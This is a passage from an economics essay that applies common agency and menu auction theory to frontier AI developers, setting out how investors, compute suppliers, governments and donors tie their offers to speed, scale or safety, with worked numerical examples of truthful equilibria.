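# Common agency models of a frontier AI developer with several competing principals

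## One developer, several parties with something to offer

In common agency, several parties independently try to influence one decision-maker. Economists call the decision-maker the agent and the other parties principals. Each principal cares what the agent does and can offer or threaten something that might sway the choice. A politician courted by rival lobbies is an agent in this sense, and so is a firm under several regulators. A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, is in much the same position. Investors provide its capital, and cloud and chip companies supply its computing power. Governments buy from it and regulate it. Some donors would like it to spend more on safety. These parties want different things from the company, particularly on how fast it should move.

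Most formal work on AI competition leaves out the parties with something to offer a developer, the company that builds the models, and treats the developer as one player with one goal. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes into capability research. Its payoff depends on a commercial prize and the survival of its own stake, but not on its customers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, and each maximises a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Other models treat countries as the players. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries and assumes that companies follow national priorities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*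 (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states, but lists this as a limitation because a real national policy comes out of many "nested games" among people inside the country.

These simplifications are reasonable for studying rivalry, but they make the developer's preference for speed an assumption, which nobody in the model can change by paying the developer to act differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms only their own profits, and they remark in a footnote that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account. So it matters whose losses count in the developer's decision, and how they come to count. Someone who would lose from an accident can make their losses count by paying the developer to avoid it, but someone who would gain from an early release can also pay for that.

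### The terms, and a shared secretary

The basic model of such offers comes from Bernheim and Whinston (1986), *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*. In a menu auction, the principals simultaneously submit menus, each listing a payment for every action the agent might take. The agent then picks the action that leaves it best off, and each principal pays what it offered for that action.

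One of Bernheim and Whinston's everyday examples is an academic secretary who works for several professors, each trying to move up the queue. Suppose the secretary has one free afternoon. Professor Adams wants a grant application typed, and Professor Baker wants exam papers prepared. The secretary can spend the whole afternoon on either job, split it between the two, or go home. The table gives invented dollar figures for each possibility.

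| What the secretary does | Worth to Adams | Worth to Baker | Secretary's cost | Joint surplus | Adams offers | Baker offers | Secretary keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only for Adams | 60 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Works only for Baker | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Splits the afternoon | 40 | 35 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Goes home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A principal's gross payoff is what an action is worth to it before any payment, and its net payoff is what remains after the payment. If the secretary splits the afternoon, Adams's net payoff is 40 − 20 = 20 and Baker's is 35 − 25 = 10. The joint surplus is the sum of the gross payoffs minus the agent's own cost. Payments cancel out because the secretary receives whatever the professors pay. Splitting the afternoon gives the largest joint surplus, 60, and the secretary keeps half of it.

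These offers form an equilibrium because neither principal can do better by changing its own menu while the other menu stays the same, given that the agent will take the best deal available. If Adams cut both offers by a dollar, to 19 for the split and 39 for the whole afternoon, the secretary would keep 29 from either of those and 30 from working only for Baker. The secretary would therefore work only for Baker, leaving Adams with nothing. Adams could instead win the whole afternoon by bidding slightly more than 40, but would then keep slightly less than 20, which is no improvement. Baker can't gain by changing its offers either. As the last column shows, the secretary is indifferent between the three working options. Bernheim and Whinston point out that in equilibrium such ties always go to the option with the highest total payoff, and that the ties would disappear if money had a smallest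 unit.

The secretary earns more because the professors bid separately. They pay 45 dollars, whereas a joint offer of 15 dollars would have covered the cost of splitting the afternoon. Bernheim and Whinston find more generally that the decision-maker's reward rises with the conflict between the bidders. A developer whose backers disagree about what it should do may benefit for the same reason.

An action is efficient for the parties if it maximizes the joint surplus of those in the game, regardless of its effect on everyone else. If a rushed half-afternoon puts mistakes into the exam papers, the students bear a loss that the table doesn't include. This limitation matters a great deal for AI, because most of the people a serious accident would hurt have made the developer no offer. Bernheim and Whinston proved that there is always an equilibrium that is efficient in this limited sense, but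 they also gave examples of equilibria that are not.

Applying the model to a developer takes some interpretation. The action might be how the developer divides computing power between capability and safety research, or how long it tests a system before release. Few principals would write out a payment for every possibility, but the model does not require this. An investor who signals that the next round of funding depends on a launch by summer has in effect submitted a menu with two entries. Bernheim and Whinston's own examples are often this informal. They include regular diners who become known for tying tips to good service, and an industry in which retired regulators tend to find well-paid jobs.

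*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) treats a corporation's stockholders as one principal, even when they disagree about the firm's aims, because voting and other procedures give them a single collective decision on what to pay the managers. Stockholders and creditors count as two principals because they set their terms separately. By that test, a developer's ordinary shareholders acting through a board are one principal. A cloud company that owns shares and also sells the developer computing power is another, because it can decide on its own whether to supply that computing power.

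Common agency still treats the developer as a single decision-maker. It describes the pressures on the company in more detail but explains little about quarrels between its founders and its staff. In the most general version of their second model, Bernheim and Whinston allow the agent's "choice" to come from a complicated process inside an organisation that maximises nothing in particular. Their sharper results, however, require an agent with consistent preferences.

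### Offers a developer can refuse and rules it cannot

A developer can turn down an investor and look for another, but it cannot turn down a law. Theorists call common agency delegated in the first case and intrinsic in the second. In *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information*, Martimort and Stole (2025) use "delegated" when the agent may accept any subset of the offers, and "intrinsic" when it must either accept them all or reject them all and give up the activity. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is intrinsic in this sense for a company with European customers, because the company can decline its terms only by no longer serving that market.

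In 1986, Bernheim and Whinston defined delegated and intrinsic agency slightly differently, by where the agent's power to decide came from. Agency was delegated if several parties had voluntarily handed over that power, as manufacturers do when they sell through a common broker, and intrinsic if the agent held it naturally. A developer decides what to train because it owns the project, and no investor gave it that right, so under the older definition almost all of its relationships would be intrinsic, including those with investors it is free to ignore. The later definition, which depends on what the agent can refuse, fits an AI developer better.

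Under delegated agency, a principal has no reason to include negative payments in its offer, because the developer would reject an offer that took money away. A donor who dislikes a developer's plans can therefore withhold a grant but cannot impose a fine. Each principal's offer must also leave the developer at least as well off as it would be if it rejected that offer and dealt only with the others. A state that can tax or penalise the developer faces neither constraint, because the developer cannot refuse its terms. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston assume that any single principal can make the agent abandon the activity by setting harsh enough terms. Under that assumption, one government could stop a project that every other principal was willing to pay for.

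Real developers face a mixture of delegated and intrinsic agency, and a government can take part in both. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a voluntary American arrangement under which developers may hand a new model to the government for up to 30 days before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary; according to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but carries no penalties. Formally, a developer can refuse either one, so both look like offers under delegated agency. But a company that hopes for federal contracts may not feel free to refuse. If it expects to lose those contracts by saying no, the request comes with an unwritten menu in which the contracts depend on its answer.

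### Where the theory came from, and what it has not yet covered

Economists had studied particular cases before 1986, such as a sharecropper who answers to both a landlord and a creditor. Bernheim and Whinston published the general theory in two papers that year. In *Menu Auctions*, the principals can see what the agent does and pay for the action itself, while in *Common Agency* they see only results, such as profits or pollution levels, and must base payment on those. Lobbying became one of the best-known applications, and Martimort and Stole trace the menu-auction model's spread from Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's 1994 work on trade policy to public finance, industrial organisation and environmental economics. Other theorists used common agency to study regulation, the privatisation of state firms and the taxation of multinationals, often with an agent who knows something its principals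 do not.

Common agency theory is still developing. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) sets out one of its foundations, the menu theorem: principals can use plain menus to reach any equilibrium outcome they could reach with elaborate contracts. An analyst can therefore consider only menus without missing any of these outcomes. Feng adds that the theorem does not determine which menus the principals will offer, because each principal's best menu depends on all the others.

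Nobody seems to have applied this body of work in full to an AI developer. Searches of preprints and the wider web, repeated in December 2026, found no published model in which investors, suppliers, governments and donors submit competing offers to a company building frontier AI, though one may exist. The searches did find some related models. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI provider's business customers bear costs when its models are unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among the customers generally raises the provider's spending on safety. This is close to common agency because outsiders pay more for safety, but the customers pay an access fee and do not bid against one another over what the provider should do.

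Two other papers use the vocabulary of common agency but have less to do with an AI developer facing several principals. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats conflicts between several principals as a legal problem, but the principals are an AI system's users, who may number in the millions, and the agent is the system rather than the company that built it. *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (2023) has two principals and one agent, who divides effort between two projects. When the principals' profits are entirely opposed, they undercut each other until each takes the smallest possible cut of the agent's earnings, the same kind of competition that produced the secretary's 30 dollars. When their profits are aligned, they take more. However, the model doesn't include a developer or a choice between speed and care.

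For now, any conclusion about a developer has to come from applying general theorems to its situation, with invented figures where an example needs them. Such theorems would complement the race models. In Gan's contest, a lab hurries because whoever arrives early gets a prize. Part of that prize has to come from other parties, perhaps an investor who pays more for a leader or a government that wants the best model first, and those parties could in principle pay for something other than speed.

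Two questions remain about a developer with competing principals. The first is when their separate offers lead it to the action that is efficient for the parties. The second is when those offers push it into capability racing, where it puts speed ahead of safety because a rival might get there first. Both can happen at once, because racing may be efficient for the parties who can make an offer if all of them gain from speed.

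## What investors, suppliers, governments and donors can offer or withhold

A menu influences the agent only through the differences between its entries. If Professor Adams had promised the secretary 20 dollars even for going home, the money would have been a gift and would not have affected the afternoon's work. The same is true of the much larger sums offered to AI developers. To judge how strong an incentive a party gives a developer, one has to know which act its money depends on, whether it can observe that act, and how much the developer would lose by doing something else. The best-documented developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their publicly traded backers must describe large deals to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Anthropic itself filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, but the companies have blacked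 out many of the most important terms.

### Investors

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but that it could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. SoftBank in effect offered a menu of two payments, with $20 billion depending on the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October. The condition was easy to observe, and it concerned the company's legal form rather than how fast or carefully it built models. It probably still favoured speed, because the new form let OpenAI sell ordinary shares and so raise more money for computing power.

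In a deal signed in February 2026, Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion at the start and promised another $35 billion. According to its SEC filing, Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but must buy all of them once OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have to pay within five business days of the milestone being met, that the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, and that Amazon had redacted the description of the milestone.

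Shortly before the signing, The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that the milestone was achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. If so, the $35 billion would have been a reward for capability itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to deny this, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But his remark was about deals that end at AGI, and it doesn't rule out a payment that depends on reaching AGI.

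Amazon paid before any listing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June. Amazon's filing doesn't identify any milestone that released the money, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). A milestone would have forced Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within days, so the first $13.7 billion looks voluntary. Amazon may simply have wanted the shares, a stake of about 5% according to Lee's *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (2026). If so, the condition had less influence on OpenAI than its wording suggests. Once Amazon had paid, it had no more money to withhold under that agreement.

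Anthropic's two largest technology backers also pay in stages. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and $30 billion more if Anthropic hit performance targets, as Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported. Amazon had invested $5 billion the same week, with up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Contracts that Anthropic later filed tie Google's money to Anthropic's revenue and Amazon's to units of computing capacity, though the figures are redacted (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

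Revenue works well as a contract target because accountants already check it, but it may reward haste. A company with a revenue target has a reason to release products early, since delaying them for extra testing could make it lose sales and miss the target. However, an embarrassing accident would also hurt sales, and business customers may pay more for a safer model, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* argues. A revenue target therefore rewards safety that customers notice and will pay for, but not protection for anyone else.

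Microsoft, an earlier investor in OpenAI, has offered permissions where others offered cash. It once had the first right to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies. GeekWire reports that Microsoft gave up both restrictions in October 2025 in exchange for OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. As of February 2026, Microsoft still received a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue that came through other cloud companies, so it gained from OpenAI's growth whichever company supplied the computing power.

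Ordinary buyers of Anthropic's shares will have much less to bargain with. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company has five classes of common stock and is selling only one of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The large business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. An outside shareholder who wants Anthropic to go faster or slower can sell or decline to buy more, but can't outvote the founders' company on general matters.

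Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that investors could price the risk of frontier AI but more often price its speed, and that the money already committed will keep the companies from slowing down. The terms above support a milder claim. Investors have tied funding to a new legal form, revenue, computing capacity and possibly a listing. A developer can reach most of these sooner by growing faster, but no disclosed condition directly rewards faster capability progress or safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic expects the buyers of its shares to dislike such costs, which is consistent with the argument in *Who Can Say No?*.

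### Suppliers of computing power

With suppliers, money mostly flows from the developer to the principal. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the first year's bill. The company isn't short of money for now, since Mowshowitz puts its funds on hand at $131 billion.

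Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The firmer commitments include minimum payments to three cloud companies: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). OpenAI has signed for similar amounts, but outsiders know less about how it could cancel. AIStockWire's own tally, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), attributes $730.4 billion of contracts to OpenAI, most of it with no disclosed cancellation terms.

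Suppliers influence the developer by offering capacity, credit and investment only on certain terms, and these totals don't measure the strength of that influence. In Bernheim and Whinston's basic model, the agent values every dollar equally, so a bill that stays the same whatever the agent does has no effect on its choice. But a real company can run out of cash, so large upcoming bills make early revenue more attractive, and long commitments can limit its later choices.

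A supplier that withdrew its computing capacity would leave the developer with fewer chips or force it to buy replacement capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $5.0 billion on such commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and it said they cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. This was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Some contracts make withdrawal easy. InterCapital describes one computing deal, apparently for the Colossus machines run by SpaceX, that either side can leave at 90 days' notice. But AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end its minimum-payment contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only in limited circumstances, such as a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix.

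According to Rijo, Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash, but only for rent on chips that Broadcom supplies. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest compounds quarterly. At 9%, an unpaid debt doubles in about eight years. Anthropic can't spend this credit on safety staff or an outside audit, but it can use the chips for safety research as easily as for capability research. The condition therefore favours a larger operation without determining what that operation does.

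Some chip makers also invest in their own customers. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia chips. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI had announced a letter of intent for an investment of up to $100 billion, which Nvidia would pay in stages as each gigawatt of its systems went into service. (A gigawatt is about the electric power output of one large nuclear reactor.) A letter of intent binds neither side, and Nvidia's contribution to OpenAI's February 2026 funding round was $30 billion. The Standard reported that Nvidia and SoftBank each planned to pay $30 billion in three instalments over the year, and mentioned no conditions on the payments. Payments that depend only on the date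 give the developer no reason to choose one action over another, except that an unhappy investor might try to get out of the deal.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offered OpenAI a payment that grows in steps with its chip purchases, which both companies can measure. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares. The first portion vests when OpenAI deploys one gigawatt of AMD chips, and further portions vest as purchases rise towards six gigawatts, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain levels.

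The same companies are often both investors and suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts eighteen ties between Anthropic and its partners, and treats Google's shares and Google's cloud contract as two. In a common agency model, both belong to one principal. Google has an option to buy another $10 billion of non-voting stock at the listing price, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) notes that any purchase would reduce what Anthropic could draw from a separate financing facility. Amazon tied its two roles in OpenAI even more closely. On the day it promised the $35 billion, OpenAI agreed to expand its Amazon cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, and any unpaid part of the equity promise would end if a related collaboration agreement ended.

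### Governments

A government can buy from a developer or refuse to, and it can also forbid conduct and impose fines. Its purchases are small compared with the deals above. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $200 million a day.

A government can threaten a developer with losses greater than the value of its contract. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* describes how the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws in 2026. Such sanctions can reach beyond the government's own purchases, because contractors may have to stop using the company's models in their government work. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use, so the government was pressing against a safeguard,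 though the pressure had little to do with the pace of research.

Export rules mostly bind chip makers, and they depend on where the chips are going. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have bound developers directly, by requiring a licence to export the weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) of the most capable closed models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A developer can't get better treatment under such controls by testing for longer. Limits on sales to China might speed up American developers by leaving them more chips, but they also hold back the rivals those developers say they must stay ahead of, which could reduce the pressure to move fast.

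The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained firmer safety terms by withholding consent. Both could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 because its parent was a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object if several conditions were met. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee of the nonprofit must be able to halt the release of a model. SoftBank, another principal, probably strengthened the officials' veto by making $20 billion depend on a restructuring by December, since even a delay would then have been expensive for OpenAI.

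Three state laws apply more generally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

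A fine of this size is tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns a million dollars of revenue in about eight minutes. If the fine were the state's only incentive, almost any investor could outbid it. But most companies don't break the law whenever the gain exceeds the fine, since an open violation also brings lawsuits, bad publicity and the attention of legislators.

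The laws may matter more for what other principals learn from them. Once a developer has to report incidents and submit to audits, outsiders such as customers and investors can make their spending or funding depend on the results. The states can mainly punish failures to publish, report or undergo an audit. California can also fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable but gives the developer a reason to promise less. None of the three laws limits how fast a compliant developer can move.

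### Donors and mission bodies

A philanthropic funder once had real bargaining power over a frontier developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy explained that Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The money was for general support, so no payment depended on a particular decision about a model, but the board seat gave the donor a say in such decisions. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit, and $10 million a year was a large contribution. Amazon's first payment to OpenAI in 2026 was 500 times the entire grant.

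Today the safety side relies mostly on bodies inside the companies. Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds the models. It also received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation therefore has a financial reason to want fast commercial growth, even though its mission gives it a reason to restrain the company.

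Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such stake. The company created it as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and its special class of shares carries no economic rights. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but it is less clear how far it would use this power to slow the company. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the appointment of the economist Ben Bernanke, announced in 2026, fits that description. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust.

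The Trust and the Foundation are awkward to model as principals with menus. The Trust has no money to offer for a slower release. Its power is over who runs the company, and common agency models take the agent's preferences as given before any principal makes an offer. A board that cared more about accidents would behave like a developer with a higher cost of rushing, and every investor would then have to pay more for speed. In the model's terms, the Trust and the Foundation influence the agent's own costs rather than the offers made to it. The threat of dismissal does resemble a penalty, but nobody has written down which acts would trigger it.

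Rijo found irrevocable agreements that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities that own part of the company. Those charities can't use their votes to put pressure on it. Anthropic also funds philanthropy by matching donations, and it recorded a $2.0 billion charge for this programme in the third quarter of 2026. Donors whose wealth comes from a developer's shares may care deeply about safety, but they lose money if they slow the company down.

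Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The evaluators cannot stop a release, but they can inspect and warn, and they could tell a donor or a government whether the developer had done what it was paid to do.

### The terms side by side

The direction of push in this table is a judgement about each term's likely effect. "Scale" means the term rewards using more computing power, which usually helps capability work but doesn't exclude safety work.

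| Principal | Instrument | Condition | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025) | Up to $40 billion, or $20 billion | Restructuring by the end of 2025 | Speed, indirectly |
| Amazon (OpenAI, 2026) | $35 billion after a first $15 billion | Undisclosed milestone or a listing; Amazon could pay sooner | Probably speed |
| Google (Anthropic, 2026) | $30 billion after a first $10 billion | Revenue targets | Mostly speed |
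| Amazon (Anthropic, 2026) | Up to $20 billion after a first $5 billion | Computing capacity | Scale |
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft as cloud suppliers to Anthropic | Long-term capacity | Minimum payments, whether or not Anthropic uses it | Neither directly; the bills favour early revenue |
| Broadcom (Anthropic) | Up to $42 billion of credit | Only for chip rent | Scale |
| AMD (OpenAI) | Warrants for up to 160 million shares | Gigawatts deployed and AMD's share price | Scale |
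| US federal government | Contracts, sanctions, export licences | Terms of use; destination of chips | Mixed; against a safeguard in the 2026 dispute |
| California, New York and Illinois | Fines and legal duties | Publishing, reporting or audits, depending on the state | Safety, weakly |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Consent to OpenAI's restructuring | Safety and governance terms | Safety |
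| Open Philanthropy (OpenAI, 2017) | $30 million and a role in oversight | A seat on the board | Safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appointing and removing directors; a large shareholding | The Foundation's judgement | Mixed |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Electing and removing a board majority | The trustees' judgement | Safety in principle |

None of these is a full menu with a payment for every action the developer might take. AMD's warrants come closest, because the reward rises in several steps. SoftBank's 2025 offer is a clear menu with two entries. Google's revenue targets may form a longer schedule, but the figures are blacked out, so it is impossible to tell. Amazon's promise to OpenAI looked like a two-entry menu at signing, but Amazon then paid without waiting for a listing.

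In the contracts with graded or conditional payments, the payments mostly depend on revenue and computing capacity, which are easy to measure. The safety terms are mainly duties, vetoes and board seats. No disclosed term would pay a developer for three more months of testing, and the delay might make it miss a revenue target. An investor or customer could still reward the delay informally.

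## How a menu auction works and why truthful offers give an efficient choice

Suppose a donor offers to pay a developer to go slower, while an investor, a cloud partner and a government make their own offers. The donor's money might buy a delay, or it might only raise the price the others have to pay for speed. Bernheim and Whinston's theorems about menu auctions let us work out which would happen.

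In this example, a developer chooses among three release plans, Slow, Measured and Fast, which differ in how long it tests a new model before selling it. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for each plan's value to each principal before any payment. The developer has no preference among the plans, so its cost is zero under every plan.

| | Slow | Measured | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
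| Investor | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Cloud partner | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Government | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Donor | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Joint surplus | 7 | 18 | 20 |

The investor and the cloud partner gain most from an early release. The government wants a capable model soon but would like some testing first, and the donor wants as much testing as possible. Fast has the largest joint surplus, so it is efficient for the parties, but the table does not include effects on the public.

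### The rules of the game

Principal i gets a gross payoff gᵢ(s) from action s and offers the developer fᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for it, so its net payoff is nᵢ = gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s). The developer picks the action that maximizes F(s) − d(s), where F(s) is the sum of all the offers for s and d(s) is the developer's own cost.

The floor of zero suits investors and donors, whose offers the developer can refuse. Bernheim and Whinston show that a game with any other floor can be turned into an equivalent one with a floor of zero by shifting everyone's payoffs, so the model also covers a government that can fine the developer up to a fixed amount.

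They also assume that the principals know one another's payoffs, and defend this for construction contracts because rival builders usually have a good idea of each other's costs. The assumption is harder to defend for frontier AI, where companies black out the key figures in their contracts, although the large backers probably know more than the public does.

A set of menus and a chosen action s form an equilibrium exactly when these conditions hold for every principal i:

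- **No offer is negative.** fᵢ(t) ≥ 0 for every action t.
- **The developer takes its best deal.** F(s) − d(s) ≥ F(t) − d(t) for every action t.
- **The principal would not gain by buying a different action.** gᵢ(s) + F₋ᵢ(s) − d(s) ≥ gᵢ(t) + F₋ᵢ(t) − d(t) for every action t, where F₋ᵢ is the total that the other principals offer.
- **The principal does not overpay.** There is some action t that the developer likes exactly as much as s and for which fᵢ(t) = 0.

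To move the developer from action s to action t, a principal has to compensate it for whatever it would lose by switching. This is worth doing only if the principal and the developer would together be better off at t, counting the other principals' offers.

The condition on overpaying holds because a principal who offered money for every option that is best for the developer could reduce all those offers slightly without changing the developer's choice. In equilibrium, the developer therefore always has an equally good option that doesn't need that principal's money. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, state the same condition in terms of income, with the agent earning exactly what it would earn if any one principal offered nothing and the others kept their menus unchanged.

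### Truthful offers

Many sets of menus satisfy these conditions, and some lead the developer to pick an action that is inefficient for the parties. Bernheim and Whinston therefore focus on equilibria in which every offer is truthful. To make a truthful offer, a principal chooses an amount nᵢ to keep and offers any value above it. Its offer for action t is gᵢ(t) − nᵢ, or zero if that would be negative. Its payments for any two actions then differ by exactly as much as the actions differ in worth to it, unless a negative amount was raised to zero.

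For example, an investor might value Fast at 10 and Measured at 6, and want to keep a gain of 7. It offers 3 for Fast and nothing for Measured, which is worth less to it than the 7 it wants to keep. The offer is truthful only about differences in value, since the investor never has to reveal that Fast is worth 10 to it.

Bernheim and Whinston consider several manufacturers who share one sales agent. They show that a truthful offer would pay the agent a commission equal to the full gap between price and production cost on every extra unit sold. The manufacturers can then recover their profit through a fixed franchise fee. AMD's warrants for OpenAI are similar because they grow with OpenAI's chip purchases. They would be truthful if each increase in the warrants matched what the extra purchases were worth to AMD, but outsiders cannot check that.

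Here is one set of truthful offers for the four principals.

| | Slow | Measured | Fast | Keeps if the developer picks Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor offers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Cloud partner offers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Government offers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Donor offers | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer would receive | 5 | 4 | 5 | |

The developer is indifferent between Slow and Fast, and the tie goes to Fast because its joint surplus is larger. No principal can do better by changing its own menu. The donor would have to offer more than 5 to win Slow, which is worth only 5 to it, or more than 4 to win Measured, which is worth only 3. The government could get Measured by raising its offer from 1 to slightly more than 2, but it would then keep less than 3, compared with the 4 it already has.

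The investor and the cloud partner both want Fast, and neither gains by leaving the other to pay for it, because the developer would choose Slow if either cut its offer. For example, if the cloud partner cut its offer from 2 to 1, Fast would bring the developer only 4, while Slow would still bring 5. The developer would choose Slow, and the cloud partner would lose the 4 it now keeps by trying to save 1. Bernheim and Whinston raise the worry that principals might hold back, because the game looks much like a collection for a public project, where people tend to give less and hope that others will pay.

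The investor's and the cloud partner's menus each have only one positive entry. A contract that rewards a single outcome can therefore be a truthful offer, even though it doesn't look like a full schedule of payments.

### Why a principal loses nothing by being truthful

Bernheim and Whinston's first theorem is that every principal has a truthful best reply, whatever the others offer. To see why, suppose the investor has a best reply that isn't truthful and gets it Fast for 3. The investor can replace that menu with the truthful one that also offers 3 for Fast.

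If the developer still picks Fast, the investor is as well off as before. If the developer switches to another action, the investor must be offering more for that action under the new menu than under the old one, so the new offer is above zero. A truthful investor keeps the same amount, 7, from every action for which it offers anything, so it loses nothing from the switch.

This doesn't prove that real principals will be truthful, since a menu of another shape may do just as well. The case for expecting truthful menus is that they are convenient. Dixit and colleagues argue that when everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the principals have "nothing to hide", and that truthful menus are an easy way for them to reach an efficient result while each still takes as much as it can. Boultzis (2020) writes in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* that these equilibria have become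 popular because they are easy to calculate, efficient and plausible, where "plausible" refers to the theorem about best replies.

### Why the developer then picks the efficient action

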